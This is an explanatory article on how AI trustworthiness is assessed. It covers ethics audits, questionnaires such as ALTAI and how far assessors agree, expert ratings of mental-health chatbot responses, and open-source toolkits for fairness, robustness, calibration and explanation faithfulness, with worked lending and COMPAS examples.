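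The results also depend on who is invited. Vetter and colleagues say their earlier panels lacked experts in human behaviour and in how people interact with machines. This was a serious gap in Copenhagen, where the main question was why people didn't act on what a machine showed them. It is less clear how well patients were represented. Zicari and colleagues describe the team as including patient representatives, while Vetter and colleagues write that future healthcare assessments would benefit from having them.

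Z-Inspection gives no score and has no standard list of required evidence, so its reports are hard to compare. Nobody could tell from them, for example, whether the Copenhagen software deserves more reliance than the lung-scan software. A system's owners can also withhold information or ignore the advice, because the process is voluntary.

MANOLO, a European project on AI for devices with limited computing resources, such as industrial robots and medical equipment, adopted Z-Inspection as its assessment method. Plachimowicz (2025), in *A Survey of Methods for Assessing Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that Z-Inspection lacked detailed tools for evaluating technical robustness and searched research published since 2018 for methods to fill the gap. These ranged from checklists and audits to statistical methods and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof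 to check that a system meets a specification. Many were too general or lacked clear enough instructions. Plachimowicz therefore proposed a hybrid in which the panel keeps its discussions and adds technical procedures and metrics for properties such as reliability. This is a sensible division of labour, but it would also require the technical specialists that volunteer panels have had trouble finding.

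### Ethics-based auditing

A Z-Inspection examines one system at a time, usually as a one-off exercise. In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021) want ethical assessment to become part of how organisations are run. They define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The auditor can be a public body, an outside contractor or a department of the same organisation, as long as it works independently of day-to-day management.

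An audit can examine the reasoning behind a system's decisions (a functionality audit), its source code (a code audit) or the effects of its outputs (an impact audit). The Copenhagen panel could not have done a code audit and had little information for a functionality audit, but the randomised trial gave it good evidence of impact.

Mökander and Floridi argue that auditing should be continuous, because systems change, and that it should compare a system with the available alternatives. They see the auditor's job as making sure the organisation has asked the right questions. Such an audit can show which values a system favours, help people contest a decision and make clear who is responsible for it. They regard the choice between two incompatible definitions of fairness as a political question, which an audit can't settle. At best, it can help the organisation reach an answer it can defend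 in public.

Mökander and Floridi also list 16 constraints on what auditing can achieve. Some are technical. For instance, a system may behave differently in the real world than in tests. Others concern power and incentives. Auditors may not get the information they need, companies may try to game the audit, and nobody may fix the faults it exposes. Their article is a short commentary, and they do not test the benefits they expect.

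The two authors later spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics audit, which they describe in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). Most of the difficulties they found are common when large companies try to change. AstraZeneca had to apply common standards across largely independent units, decide what the audit should cover, get staff to understand and adopt new procedures, and find a way to measure whether anything had improved. This suggests that much of the cost of an audit is the time staff spend on coordination. It is only one case, though, and a smaller company might coordinate easily but struggle to afford the auditor's fee.

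Luciano Floridi and another group of colleagues also designed capAI (2022), an auditing procedure for organisations preparing for the EU AI Act, which was then still a draft. It has three parts. The organisation follows an internal review protocol from a system's design to its retirement, recording what it has checked at each stage. A summary datasheet contains the information the organisation would submit to a public EU database of high-risk systems, and an optional scorecard is for customers and other outsiders. Vetter and colleagues consider capAI better suited than Z-Inspection, their own method, to checking legal compliance, and compare Z-Inspection to scientific peer review. However, a capAI scorecard gives outsiders only a summary of the organisation's review of itself, without the arguments included in a Z-Inspection report.

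## How far assessors agree

Critics call ethics-based assessment subjective, which suggests that two people could assess the same system and reach different results. Researchers can test this by having several people assess the same system separately and comparing their results. How closely the results match is called the method's inter-rater reliability. If it is low, a company with a good score might have got a bad one from different assessors. High reliability doesn't prove a result right, since assessors can all make the same mistake.

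### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which assessors agree, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Suppose two assessors answer the same ten yes-or-no questions about a system and disagree on two. The observed disagreement is 2 out of 10, or 0.2. The expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the pool of all 20 would differ. If the pool contains ten yeses and ten noes, that chance is 10 in 19, or 0.526. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.526, or 0.62.

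If the assessors again disagree on two questions, but the pool contains 18 yeses and two noes, two answers drawn at random from the pool would differ only 18.9% of the time. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.189, or about −0.06. The assessors still agree on 80% of the questions, but only because both nearly always say yes; both times one assessor said no, the other said yes.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. When the answers are points on a scale, the formula can give more weight to big differences than to small ones.

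### Four assessments of one product recommender

In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (2026), Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF tried this kind of comparison with ALTAI, the EU expert group's questionnaire. Each of them assessed the same software, which recommends products on a Norwegian website for second-hand goods using data such as a user's browsing, past purchases and demographic characteristics. The company that runs the website had bought the software ready-made. Two of its senior employees, one in management and one in a technical role, completed a fourth assessment together.

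To start from the same point, the researchers mapped a buyer's path through the website and agreed which part of it they were assessing. They read through ALTAI together, separately tried out its section on human agency and oversight, and discussed the questions they had found unclear. Each then completed the full questionnaire. They had different expertise, in machine learning, data protection and human-computer interaction.

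The results still varied widely. These are approximate scores for four of the seven requirements, on ALTAI's scale from 0 to 4:

| Requirement | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0 | 3 | Below 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Low to middling | 3 | 3.5 to 4 | 1 to 1.5 |
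| Technical robustness and safety | Low | 1.5 | Low | 1 to 1.5 |

The transparency scores span the whole scale. If ALTAI's diagram plots the assessors' own ratings, as seems likely, one analyst thought the software had no transparency, while the company thought its transparency was fully adequate.

Self-interest doesn't explain the pattern well. The company gave the highest score for transparency, but it was harsher than two of the outside analysts on societal well-being and on accountability. The four assessments came closest to agreeing on robustness, which scored low in all of them, but this may show only that nobody had evidence of robustness.

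The analysts had no documentation of the training data, no security tests and no analysis of bias. The company couldn't fill the gaps, because it had bought a standard product and didn't know how it worked inside. Tokas and colleagues chose not to ask the supplier for more, because they wanted to see how ALTAI works for a typical buyer.

ALTAI's web tool made the problem of missing information worse because it has no "don't know" option. An assessor who has seen no test for bias might answer as if nobody had done one, while another might assume that an established supplier had done the usual tests. On the diagram, these guesses look the same as informed answers. Analyst 1's low scores, for example, could reflect a poor opinion of the software or a lack of information about it. Tokas and colleagues want the tool to record how confident assessors are in each answer and to carry that uncertainty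 through to the results.

They trace the variation to differences in assessors' information and value judgements. Better documentation could partly fix only the differences in information. The balance between the two probably differs by requirement. With enough evidence, assessors could check most answers about robustness, but they could know everything about a recommender and still disagree about whether using people's demographic characteristics is fair.

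This one case can't show how much each source contributed to the disagreement. The assessors differed in knowledge, expertise and values at the same time, and many questions were loose enough for people to read them differently. A larger study could give some assessors the supplier's full documentation and others only what a buyer normally sees. If the well-informed group agreed much more closely, missing information would be the main cause of disagreement. Any disagreement left in that group would suggest that the wording of the questions or the assessors' values were responsible.

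Tokas and colleagues describe the inter-rater reliability as low but don't calculate it. With only four assessments of a single product, any figure would be very imprecise. Their study is good evidence that ALTAI can give very different results when assessors know little about a system, but it provides little evidence of how ALTAI performs when they know a lot.

### How assessors and forms affect the answers

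Some differences arise before the ethics questions begin. The Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience research programme, had to show that its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* (Stahl and Leach, 2022) describes a survey adapted from ALTAI and sent to people across the project. Of the 115 respondents analysed, 40 said they worked with AI. Only 14 of these said their system was "significant", meaning that its design involved interacting with people in ways that could affect them or society. The other respondents skipped the remaining questions.

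The survey defined AI, but researchers were still unsure whether the definition covered their work. As a result, one person could have had a full assessment while another with similar software had none.

The 14 who continued had to decide which possible harms were worth mentioning. Six said that someone might misuse their system, and one of them explained that "literally anything can be used for malicious purposes". By that reasoning, the other eight should have said yes too. Stahl and Leach found that ALTAI gives little guidance on judgement calls such as how likely a harm must be before it counts or how much explanation is enough. The survey can't measure agreement because each person assessed their own system, but it does show how much the questionnaire leaves to the person answering.

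The choice of questionnaire also matters. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes an exercise held in March 2023 with 38 students at an American university. In teams of three or four, the students played the machine learning scientist, product manager and user representative at a company with a new video chatbot. Half the teams considered a chatbot for general use, and the other half considered one that interviewed job applicants. Each team completed one of three questionnaires, which came from the Canadian government, a council of US federal technology officials and Microsoft.

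Before and after the exercise, the students named the issues they thought most important. Those who had used the same form tended to add the same new concerns. Five students who had used Microsoft's form added stereotyping, and nobody else did. Several students worried about children after using the US form, the only one with questions about them. Half of the students also changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. No team discussed its product without a form, so the discussion itself may have caused some of these changes.

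The students found problems with both open and closed questions. One wrote that answers to the open questions could vary a lot "depending on who fills out" the form. Others thought yes-or-no questions and fixed categories hid important detail, and several who had used Canada's form couldn't make sense of its scores. The students were assessing an imaginary product from a one-paragraph description, so they had to guess more than a real team would, though the analysts in the Norwegian study also had to guess a good deal.

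*From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* (2026) revisits the three trials of technology for older people that Rajamäki and colleagues assessed with ALTAI in the European project SHAPES. It concludes that the results depended heavily on the assessing team's expertise, awareness of risk and incentives, which makes them hard to compare between organisations. This is plausible, but the trials can't establish it because nobody compared separate assessments of the same technology. The 2026 paper says that multidisciplinary teams carried out the assessments, whereas the original study reports that one leader represented each trial.

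### Psychiatrists rating chatbots

The best measurements of agreement come from a different kind of assessment, in which experts rate chatbot responses. Developers use such ratings to train language models and to test their safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models. The models were answering invented messages from people with problems such as depression, psychosis or addiction.

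The psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of any potential harm. They used written descriptions of each score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going over the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, rather than from differences between the raters and random error. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, so agreement was poor on every factor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.22 to 0.56, which is fair at best. The highest alpha for any factor was 0.21, but researchers usually want at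 least 0.67.

Raters agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response set out the limits of what a chatbot can do. Alpha was −0.20, which is worse than chance. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

Alpha can become negative when raters have very different standards, as they did here. Two ratings of the same response always come from different people, whereas two ratings drawn at random from the pool may both come from Rater C, in which case they will probably match.

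Interviews revealed the raters' standards. Rater C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Both views are reasonable, but averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which reflects neither view.

The psychiatrists' ratings differed most on responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a mistake could be most dangerous. They differed least on responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

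Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that more training wouldn't solve the problem. Longer discussions might produce agreement, but perhaps only because some experts gave way to others. The results on boundaries support this conclusion well. The evidence is weaker for the other factors, partly because each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study couldn't measure how often they would have rated the same response differently a month later.

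The paper also contradicts itself about the harm scores, first saying that 5 is the best score on every factor and later that higher scores mean more harm. Rater C gave the highest scores for harm, which Jafari and colleagues take as a sign of a consistently strict outlook. If 5 was the best score, Rater C was the most lenient of the three on harm.

### Do narrower questions produce more agreement?

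People agreed much more closely in a study that asked for a simpler judgement. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had volunteers with a background in AI research score how much detail published reports gave about matters such as bias and energy use. A report got 0 for no evaluation of the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Pairs of volunteers scored some items independently. Alpha was 0.75 for 140 items from reports released with a model and 0.83 for 250 items from later sources. The two scores were identical 85% of the time.

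Narrower questions probably produce more agreement. If the psychiatrists had only had to say whether each response stated that it came from an AI and not a professional, raters A and C would probably have given the same answer almost every time. They would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot needs to say this, but whoever wrote the question would already have made that judgement for them.

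The narrowness of the questions explains only part of the gap between the two studies. The volunteers were looking for information on a page, while the psychiatrists had to imagine how a response would affect someone they knew almost nothing about. The range of material also matters, because reports that vary from no information to full detail are easy to tell apart, which tends to raise alpha. Most of the chatbots' responses were probably more alike, since the psychiatrists' average ratings were between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5.

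Dividing a broad question into smaller ones doesn't always help either. The psychiatrists scored the severity of potential harm separately from its likelihood, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91, where the maximum is 1. The psychiatrists seem to have based both scores on one overall impression of the risk.

Agreement on a narrow question may also show little about whether people should rely on a system. A report could score 3 for carefully documenting that a model is badly biased. Reuel and colleagues say they scored only what the reports disclosed and didn't judge the quality of the evaluations. For the Norwegian recommender, assessors could easily agree on whether the supplier had published a test for bias. That would be useful, but they still wouldn't know whether the software treats people fairly.

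### When disagreement is useful

Disagreement between assessors can be one of the most useful results of an assessment, which is a good reply to the charge of subjectivity. Tokas and colleagues see ALTAI's diagrams as a starting point for discussion. When one person scores transparency at 0 and another at 4, they can ask what the second person knows that the first doesn't, or whether they mean different things by transparency. Stahl and Leach similarly value ALTAI as a "sensitising mechanism" that gets people to consider issues they might otherwise overlook. In the SHAPES trials, according to *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance*, the questions led organisations to spell out responsibilities that nobody had written down and brought people without technical training into the discussion.

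Jafari and colleagues apply the same idea to expert ratings. They recommend that experts state their clinical approach before they start, and that developers keep the ratings from each approach separate. Strong disagreement about a type of response could also be a reason to have a person review such responses once the chatbot is in use.

This reply is convincing when a team wants to improve its own system, although the evidence that ALTAI helps with this comes mostly from researchers' impressions. In the Norwegian study, the company praised ALTAI as thorough but said the exercise was "very little useful" for evaluating its recommender, because many of the questions seemed meant for firms that build their own AI.

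The reply doesn't help a customer who has to choose between two products by their scores, or a regulator who needs to treat companies alike. Someone who sees a 3 for one product and a 2 for another can't tell whether the products differ or only the assessors do.

Teams also lose much of the benefit if they fill in ALTAI together, as the expert group recommends, and produce a single diagram. They may argue productively, but the diagram will show only what they settled on. They would learn more from their disagreements if they first answered separately, as the Norwegian analysts did, and kept a record of each person's answers and reasons.

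## From a property to a number: how technical toolkits measure

Answering a questionnaire about an AI system takes judgement throughout, whereas people who run a technical toolkit make most of their decisions before the calculation starts. The software then does the same arithmetic for everyone. IBM researchers led the development of four well-known toolkits, all free and open source: AI Fairness 360 for fairness, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for robustness, AI Explainability 360 for explanations and Uncertainty Quantification 360 for confidence.

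### What goes in and what comes out

AI Fairness 360 works on tables of records. Each row usually represents a person, and the columns contain features such as income, a label recording the outcome (for example, whether the person repaid a loan) and a protected attribute such as sex or race. To assess a model, the toolkit compares a table of true outcomes with a table of the model's predictions, so it doesn't need the model itself. The user also has to specify which outcome is favourable and which group is privileged, meaning historically advantaged. In *AI Fairness 360* (2018), Bellamy, Dey and colleagues treat an income above $50,000 as favourable and men as the privileged group in US census data, but treat women as the privileged group in data on reoffending.

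The first release had 71 metrics. For each one, the toolkit returns a number, along with a line of text or a file that gives the metric's definition and ideal value. On the census data, one metric is −0.1974, because the share of women who have high incomes is almost 20 percentage points lower than the share of men who do. This metric describes the data, so a user can spot the gap before training a model.

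The toolkit also has nine algorithms for reducing bias. One of them, reweighing, makes some records count for more than others. It cut the income gap in a set of test records from −0.2021 to −0.0119. This balances the weighted records but doesn't change any woman's income. The user still has to train a model on weighted data and measure its predictions.

The other toolkits need different inputs:

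| Toolkit | What the user supplies | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | True outcomes, predictions and group labels | The gap between two groups' approval rates |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | A working model, test cases and a choice of attack | The average change needed to fool the model |
| AI Explainability 360 | A working model, a case and an explanation of the model's answer | How well the explanation matches the model's behaviour |
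| Uncertainty Quantification 360 | Predicted probabilities or ranges, and true outcomes | The average gap between forecasts and outcomes |

They suit models that sort cases or predict a quantity. A chatbot's open-ended answers usually need other tests, such as benchmarks for language models.

### Four fairness metrics for one lender

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 30 would. The lender's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups.

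| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay and approved | 48 | 24 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 70 |
| Would not repay but approved | 8 | 14 |
| Total approved | 56 | 38 |

Four common metrics give different verdicts on this model, if group A is the privileged group:

- The selection-rate difference is group B's approval rate minus group A's, or 0.38 − 0.56 = −0.18. The ideal value is 0. AI Fairness 360 calls this metric statistical parity difference.
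- The selection-rate ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.56, or 0.68, and the ideal value is 1. The toolkit's name for it is disparate impact. US regulators have a rule of thumb for hiring, the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The lender would fail a rule like this.
- The equal opportunity difference compares approval rates only among people who would repay. It is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, which is ideal.
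- Predictive parity requires equal precision, which here means the share of approved applicants who repay. Precision is 48 ÷ 56, or 0.86, in group A and 24 ÷ 38, or 0.63, in group B, so the model fails.

The model is also right about 80 of the 100 applicants in each group. The lender could truthfully say that it is equally accurate for both groups and gives everyone who would repay the same chance of a loan. A critic could point out that it approves far fewer people from group B, and that group B's loans go bad more than two and a half times as often.

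The example also assumes that someone knows which rejected applicants would have repaid. Real lenders rarely find out, so equal opportunity is much harder for them to measure than precision, which they can calculate from the loans they made.

### Why the metrics conflict

The lender can't fix this with a slightly better model, because the two groups have different base rates (the share of people who would repay). Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows why with an identity that links a group's base rate to precision and two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of repayers the model rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of non-repayers it approves.

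The identity follows from counting people. In a group of N applicants with base rate p, there are p × N repayers, and the model approves p × N × (1 − false negative rate) of them. For every good approval, there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision bad ones. In group A, for instance, there is one bad approval for every six good ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of bad approvals. Dividing that by the number of non-repayers, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

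false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

For group A, this is 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.2. For group B, it is 0.429 × 0.583 × 0.8, which is also 0.2.

If the lender wants equal precision and equal false negative rates, the second and third factors are the same for both groups. The first is still 1.5 for group A and 0.429 for group B, so group A's false positive rate has to be 3.5 times group B's. To raise group B's precision to 0.86 while still approving 24 of its repayers, the lender would have to approve only four of its non-repayers instead of 14. Someone who wouldn't repay would then have a 20% chance of a loan in group A and a 5.7% chance in group B. The selection-rate ratio would also get worse, falling to 0.5.

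Keeping the false positive rate at 20% in both groups doesn't work either. Group B would still have 14 bad approvals, so it would need 84 good ones to reach a precision of 0.86, but only 30 people in the group would repay.

The lender could instead equalise the approval rates by approving 18 more people from group B. Only six of the people it had rejected would repay, so at least 12 of the new borrowers would default. Precision in group B would fall to 0.54 at best.

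Precision and both error rates can be equal across groups in special cases, such as when the groups have the same base rate, or when the model never approves a non-repayer and rejects the same share of repayers in each group. But even a perfect model would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Its selection-rate ratio would be 0.5, so it would fail the four-fifths rule by more than the imperfect model does.

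Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent trade-offs in the fair determination of risk scores*. Unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score can't match actual outcomes in each group while also having the same average in both groups for repayers and for non-repayers. Bellamy and colleagues cite this as proof that no system can satisfy all definitions of fairness at once. Their claim is broader than the theorem, which covers only three conditions, but the lender's case shows that the problem extends to other metrics.

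### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, the program that was the subject of the 2016 reports of bias in US courts. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. As *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) recounts, the news organisation ProPublica counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as high risk, then checked who was rearrested. Among defendants who weren't rearrested, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a high-risk score. Among those who were, 28% of black and 48% of white defendants had a low-risk score.

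The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. This is close to predictive parity, while ProPublica had complained about error rates. A false positive here harms the defendant, because it gives a high-risk label to someone who won't be rearrested.

In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* points out that with these base rates, any cutoff that makes high-risk scores equally precise for both groups must produce unequal error rates. If the false negative rates were also equal, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times as high as for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, partly because the false negative rates differed.

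So both sides could be right about their figures, but the identity doesn't determine which figure a court should give more weight. For a defendant who would never reoffend, the false positive rate is the chance of getting a damaging label, while a judge reading a score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend. *Fairness in machine learning* argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, which would favour the company's side. But COMPAS could satisfy the company's criterion and still give people in one group who would not reoffend a much higher chance of a high-risk label, and it's hard to see why a court should ignore that.

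AI Fairness 360 includes the COMPAS data and can compute the figures for both sides. It treats not reoffending as the favourable outcome, so ProPublica's first comparison would appear as an equal opportunity difference of about −0.22 between black and white defendants.

These metrics all describe group averages, which can look fine even when a model treats particular people badly. The toolkit has a separate metric, consistency, that measures whether similar people get similar results. Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics mainly cover who receives which benefits and leave out matters such as compensation for people harmed by a decision.

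The figures can also be noisy. When Bellamy and colleagues split their data at random 25 times, the fairness metrics varied much more than accuracy did, especially in a credit dataset with only 1,000 people. The imaginary lender approved 38 people from group B, so one more default among them would lower the group's precision by almost three percentage points.

### Accuracy when someone alters the input

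A model can be accurate on ordinary cases and still fail when somebody deliberately makes a small change to the input. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, describe software for testing this. It searches for a change that alters the model's answer while staying as small as possible. A common metric built on the same idea is accuracy under bounded changes:

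robust accuracy = cases the model gets right after every change up to a set size ÷ all test cases

Suppose a model classifies 92 of 100 medical scans correctly. A tester then allows any pixel to change by up to 2% of its brightness range and runs an attack on every scan. If the model still gets 60 right, its measured accuracy under attack is 60%.

However, the tester has tried only some of the possible changes. A better attack might reduce the figure to 45%, so 60% is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy. The early version of the toolbox that Nicolae and colleagues describe already had 18 attacks. Some are white-box attacks, which use the model's internal workings to calculate which changes will do the most damage. Others are black-box attacks, which don't need access to those workings. For ensembles of decision trees, the toolbox can also verify robustness, which means proving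 that no change below a certain size will alter the answer.

The tester also has to decide how to measure the size of a change, for example by the number of pixels altered, the biggest change to any one pixel or the total change across the image. A model may withstand one kind of change better than another. Models are easier to compare if everyone uses the same test. RobustBench, a platform included in the survey *Trustworthy AI* (2021), tests different models with the same attack algorithm.

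The toolbox also measures empirical robustness, the average size of the smallest change to an input that fools the model. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Ghalachyan and colleagues, 2021) used this metric to compare four types of model on eight datasets. Models built from decision trees were typically the hardest to fool. But each test used one black-box attack on only 20 randomly chosen records, so a stronger attack could change the ranking.

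A limit on the size of a change makes most sense for images. On a loan application, a 2% change in income is unremarkable, but marital status can't change by 2%. The metric also leaves out ordinary changes that aren't attacks, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or a lender moving into a new region.

Singh and colleagues tested for this separately by training models on one population and trying them on another. For mortgages, they kept applications from 11 north-eastern US states apart from the rest. Across the datasets, accuracy usually fell, by 10% to 15% for some models, and fairness and resistance to attack both got much worse. A good score in one place may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will do elsewhere.

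### Whether a model's confidence is justified

Many models give a probability with each answer. If a model gives a large number of loan applicants a 90% chance of repaying, about 90% of them should repay. A model whose probabilities match outcomes in this way is well calibrated.

Ghosh, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification 360*, list several metrics for checking this, including expected calibration error. To calculate it, the software sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In each bin, it finds the gap between the average forecast and the share of people who repaid. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more people:

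expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of cases in the bin × gap in the bin)

Suppose a model gives 60 applicants a 90% chance of repaying, and 48 of them (80%) repay. It gives another 40 applicants a 30% chance, and 14 of them (35%) repay. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends partly on how the user divides the predictions into bins.

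A model can get a perfect score without helping the lender choose between applicants. Across the lender's two groups, 90 of 200 applicants would repay, so a model that gave everyone a 45% chance of repaying would have an error of zero. It would underestimate group A's repayment rate by 15 points and overestimate group B's by 15 points, but these errors would cancel out in the overall figure.

The toolkit has other metrics that help with this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, where repaying counts as 1 and defaulting as 0, so a lower score is better. The model that gives everyone a 45% chance of repaying scores 0.248. One that gives group A 60% and group B 30% scores 0.225, although both models have a calibration error of zero. Computing the calibration error separately for each group would also reveal the first model's problem.

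Some models predict a quantity, such as a house price, and give a range instead of a probability. The toolkit measures how often the true value falls inside the range (coverage) and how wide the ranges are. Users need both figures, since a range from zero to a billion dollars would nearly always contain the true price. Yet one code example in Ghosh and colleagues' paper selects the model with the highest coverage regardless of width, which could favour needlessly wide ranges.

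These metrics don't measure whether people understand the forecasts or use them sensibly. Ghosh and colleagues note that a badly communicated estimate can mislead people even if it is accurate. *A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (2022) endorses the toolkit's advice on communication and recommends also showing users where the uncertainty comes from.

### Whether an explanation matches the model

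AI Explainability 360 contains methods for explaining a model's answers. Many explanations of single decisions are lists of features with a score for how much each one mattered. A rejected applicant might learn that income mattered most, then debt, then postcode. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a metric called faithfulness, which tests whether such a list matches the model's behaviour.

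The software replaces one feature with a base value that is supposed to carry no information, and records the model's new probability for its original answer. It then restores the feature and does the same with the next one. If the explanation is right, replacing an important feature should reduce the probability more than replacing a minor one:

faithfulness = −1 × (correlation between the importance scores and the new probabilities)

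Suppose a model approves a loan with a probability of 0.90, and an explanation gives income an importance of 0.6, debt 0.3 and postcode 0.1. Replacing income cuts the probability to 0.40, replacing debt to 0.60 and replacing postcode to 0.85. The correlation between the importance scores and these new probabilities is −0.98, so faithfulness is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. An explanation that swapped the scores for income and postcode would have a faithfulness of almost −1.

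The user has to supply the base values. For a greyscale image, Arya and colleagues use zero, which makes a pixel blank. For income, it's much less obvious which value represents no information. Zero would mean that the applicant earns nothing, while the average income might be close to what the applicant earns, so the two choices could produce different scores.

Changing one feature at a time can also mislead. If a form collects both monthly and annual income, removing one may hardly change the model's output, because the model still has the other. An explanation that correctly identifies income as important could then score badly.

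Singh and colleagues measured the faithfulness of explanations from LIME, a method that approximates a model's behaviour around one case with a simpler model. The explanations were usually most faithful for logistic regression, a fairly simple model, and generally least faithful for neural networks. This may partly be because LIME typically uses a linear approximation, which suits logistic regression. The score therefore depends on the explanation method as well as the model.

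A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person reading it. Arya and colleagues call their metrics "proxies" and say the gold standard is typically human evaluation. They also point out that people need different explanations. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, while a regulator wants to know how the model behaves overall, and a single faithfulness score can't show whether an explanation meets both needs.

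### What repeatable calculations are worth

The toolkits' main strength is that anyone with the same model, data and settings can repeat a calculation. If two people get different figures for the lender's selection-rate ratio, they can compare their records and code until they find the cause. In the Norwegian study of ALTAI, by contrast, four assessments of one product gave transparency scores from 0 to 4, and nobody could say for certain why.

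Toolkits can also find problems that a discussion would probably miss. In Singh and colleagues' mortgage data, lenders had approved 94.1% of white applicants and 85.7% of black applicants. A logistic regression model trained on these data had a selection-rate ratio of 0.25, which is extremely unequal, while another type of model had a ratio of 0.95. This difference would be very hard to guess from documentation, and an organisation that measured only accuracy could easily choose the wrong model.

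Repeating a result exactly requires details that people often don't publish, including the random sample, the software version and the formula. Singh and colleagues report "balanced accuracy", usually the average of a model's accuracy on people with a positive outcome and its accuracy on people with a negative one. By that definition, the imaginary lender's model scores 0.80 for both groups. But the formula printed in their paper averages the share of positive predictions that are right and the share of negative ones that are, which gives 0.79 for group A and 0.77 for group B. The printed formula may be a mistake, but a reader would need the code to be sure.

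Outsiders often can't get access to the model or the data, so the public has to take the company's word for its figures, much as it does with a questionnaire.

### Which toolkits are still maintained

Repeating an old calculation also requires software that still runs. Of the four toolkits, all but Uncertainty Quantification 360 are now projects of the LF AI Foundation, but the rate of new releases varies a lot. None has a declared successor, though alternatives exist for some of their functions.

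The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is the best maintained. Version 1.20.1 came out in July 2025, and according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, it was still the latest in June 2026, when the toolbox was getting almost 28,000 downloads a month, some of them automated. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* records that the previous release added support for newer object-detection models and dropped it for two old machine learning frameworks. But releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical security flaw in versions up to 1.20.1. One component loads model files unsafely, so testers should be careful with models from people they don't trust.

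AI Fairness 360 gets little maintenance. Its latest version, 0.6.1, dates from April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360*, and PyPI, the main public library of Python software, still had nothing newer in October 2026. But developers updated the code in November 2025, according to Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360*, which listed 210 open issues in mid-December. The main alternative is Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022). Some companies have written their own replacements. Oracle replaced some of AI Fairness 360's metrics in its own library in April 2024 because its versions ran faster, according to the library's *Release Notes*.

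The other two toolkits are harder to use on a modern computer. Safety CLI dates the latest version of AI Explainability 360 to July 2023. PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* lists some explanation methods as needing Python 3.6 and others as needing 3.10, so users may have to install the toolkit twice to try them all.

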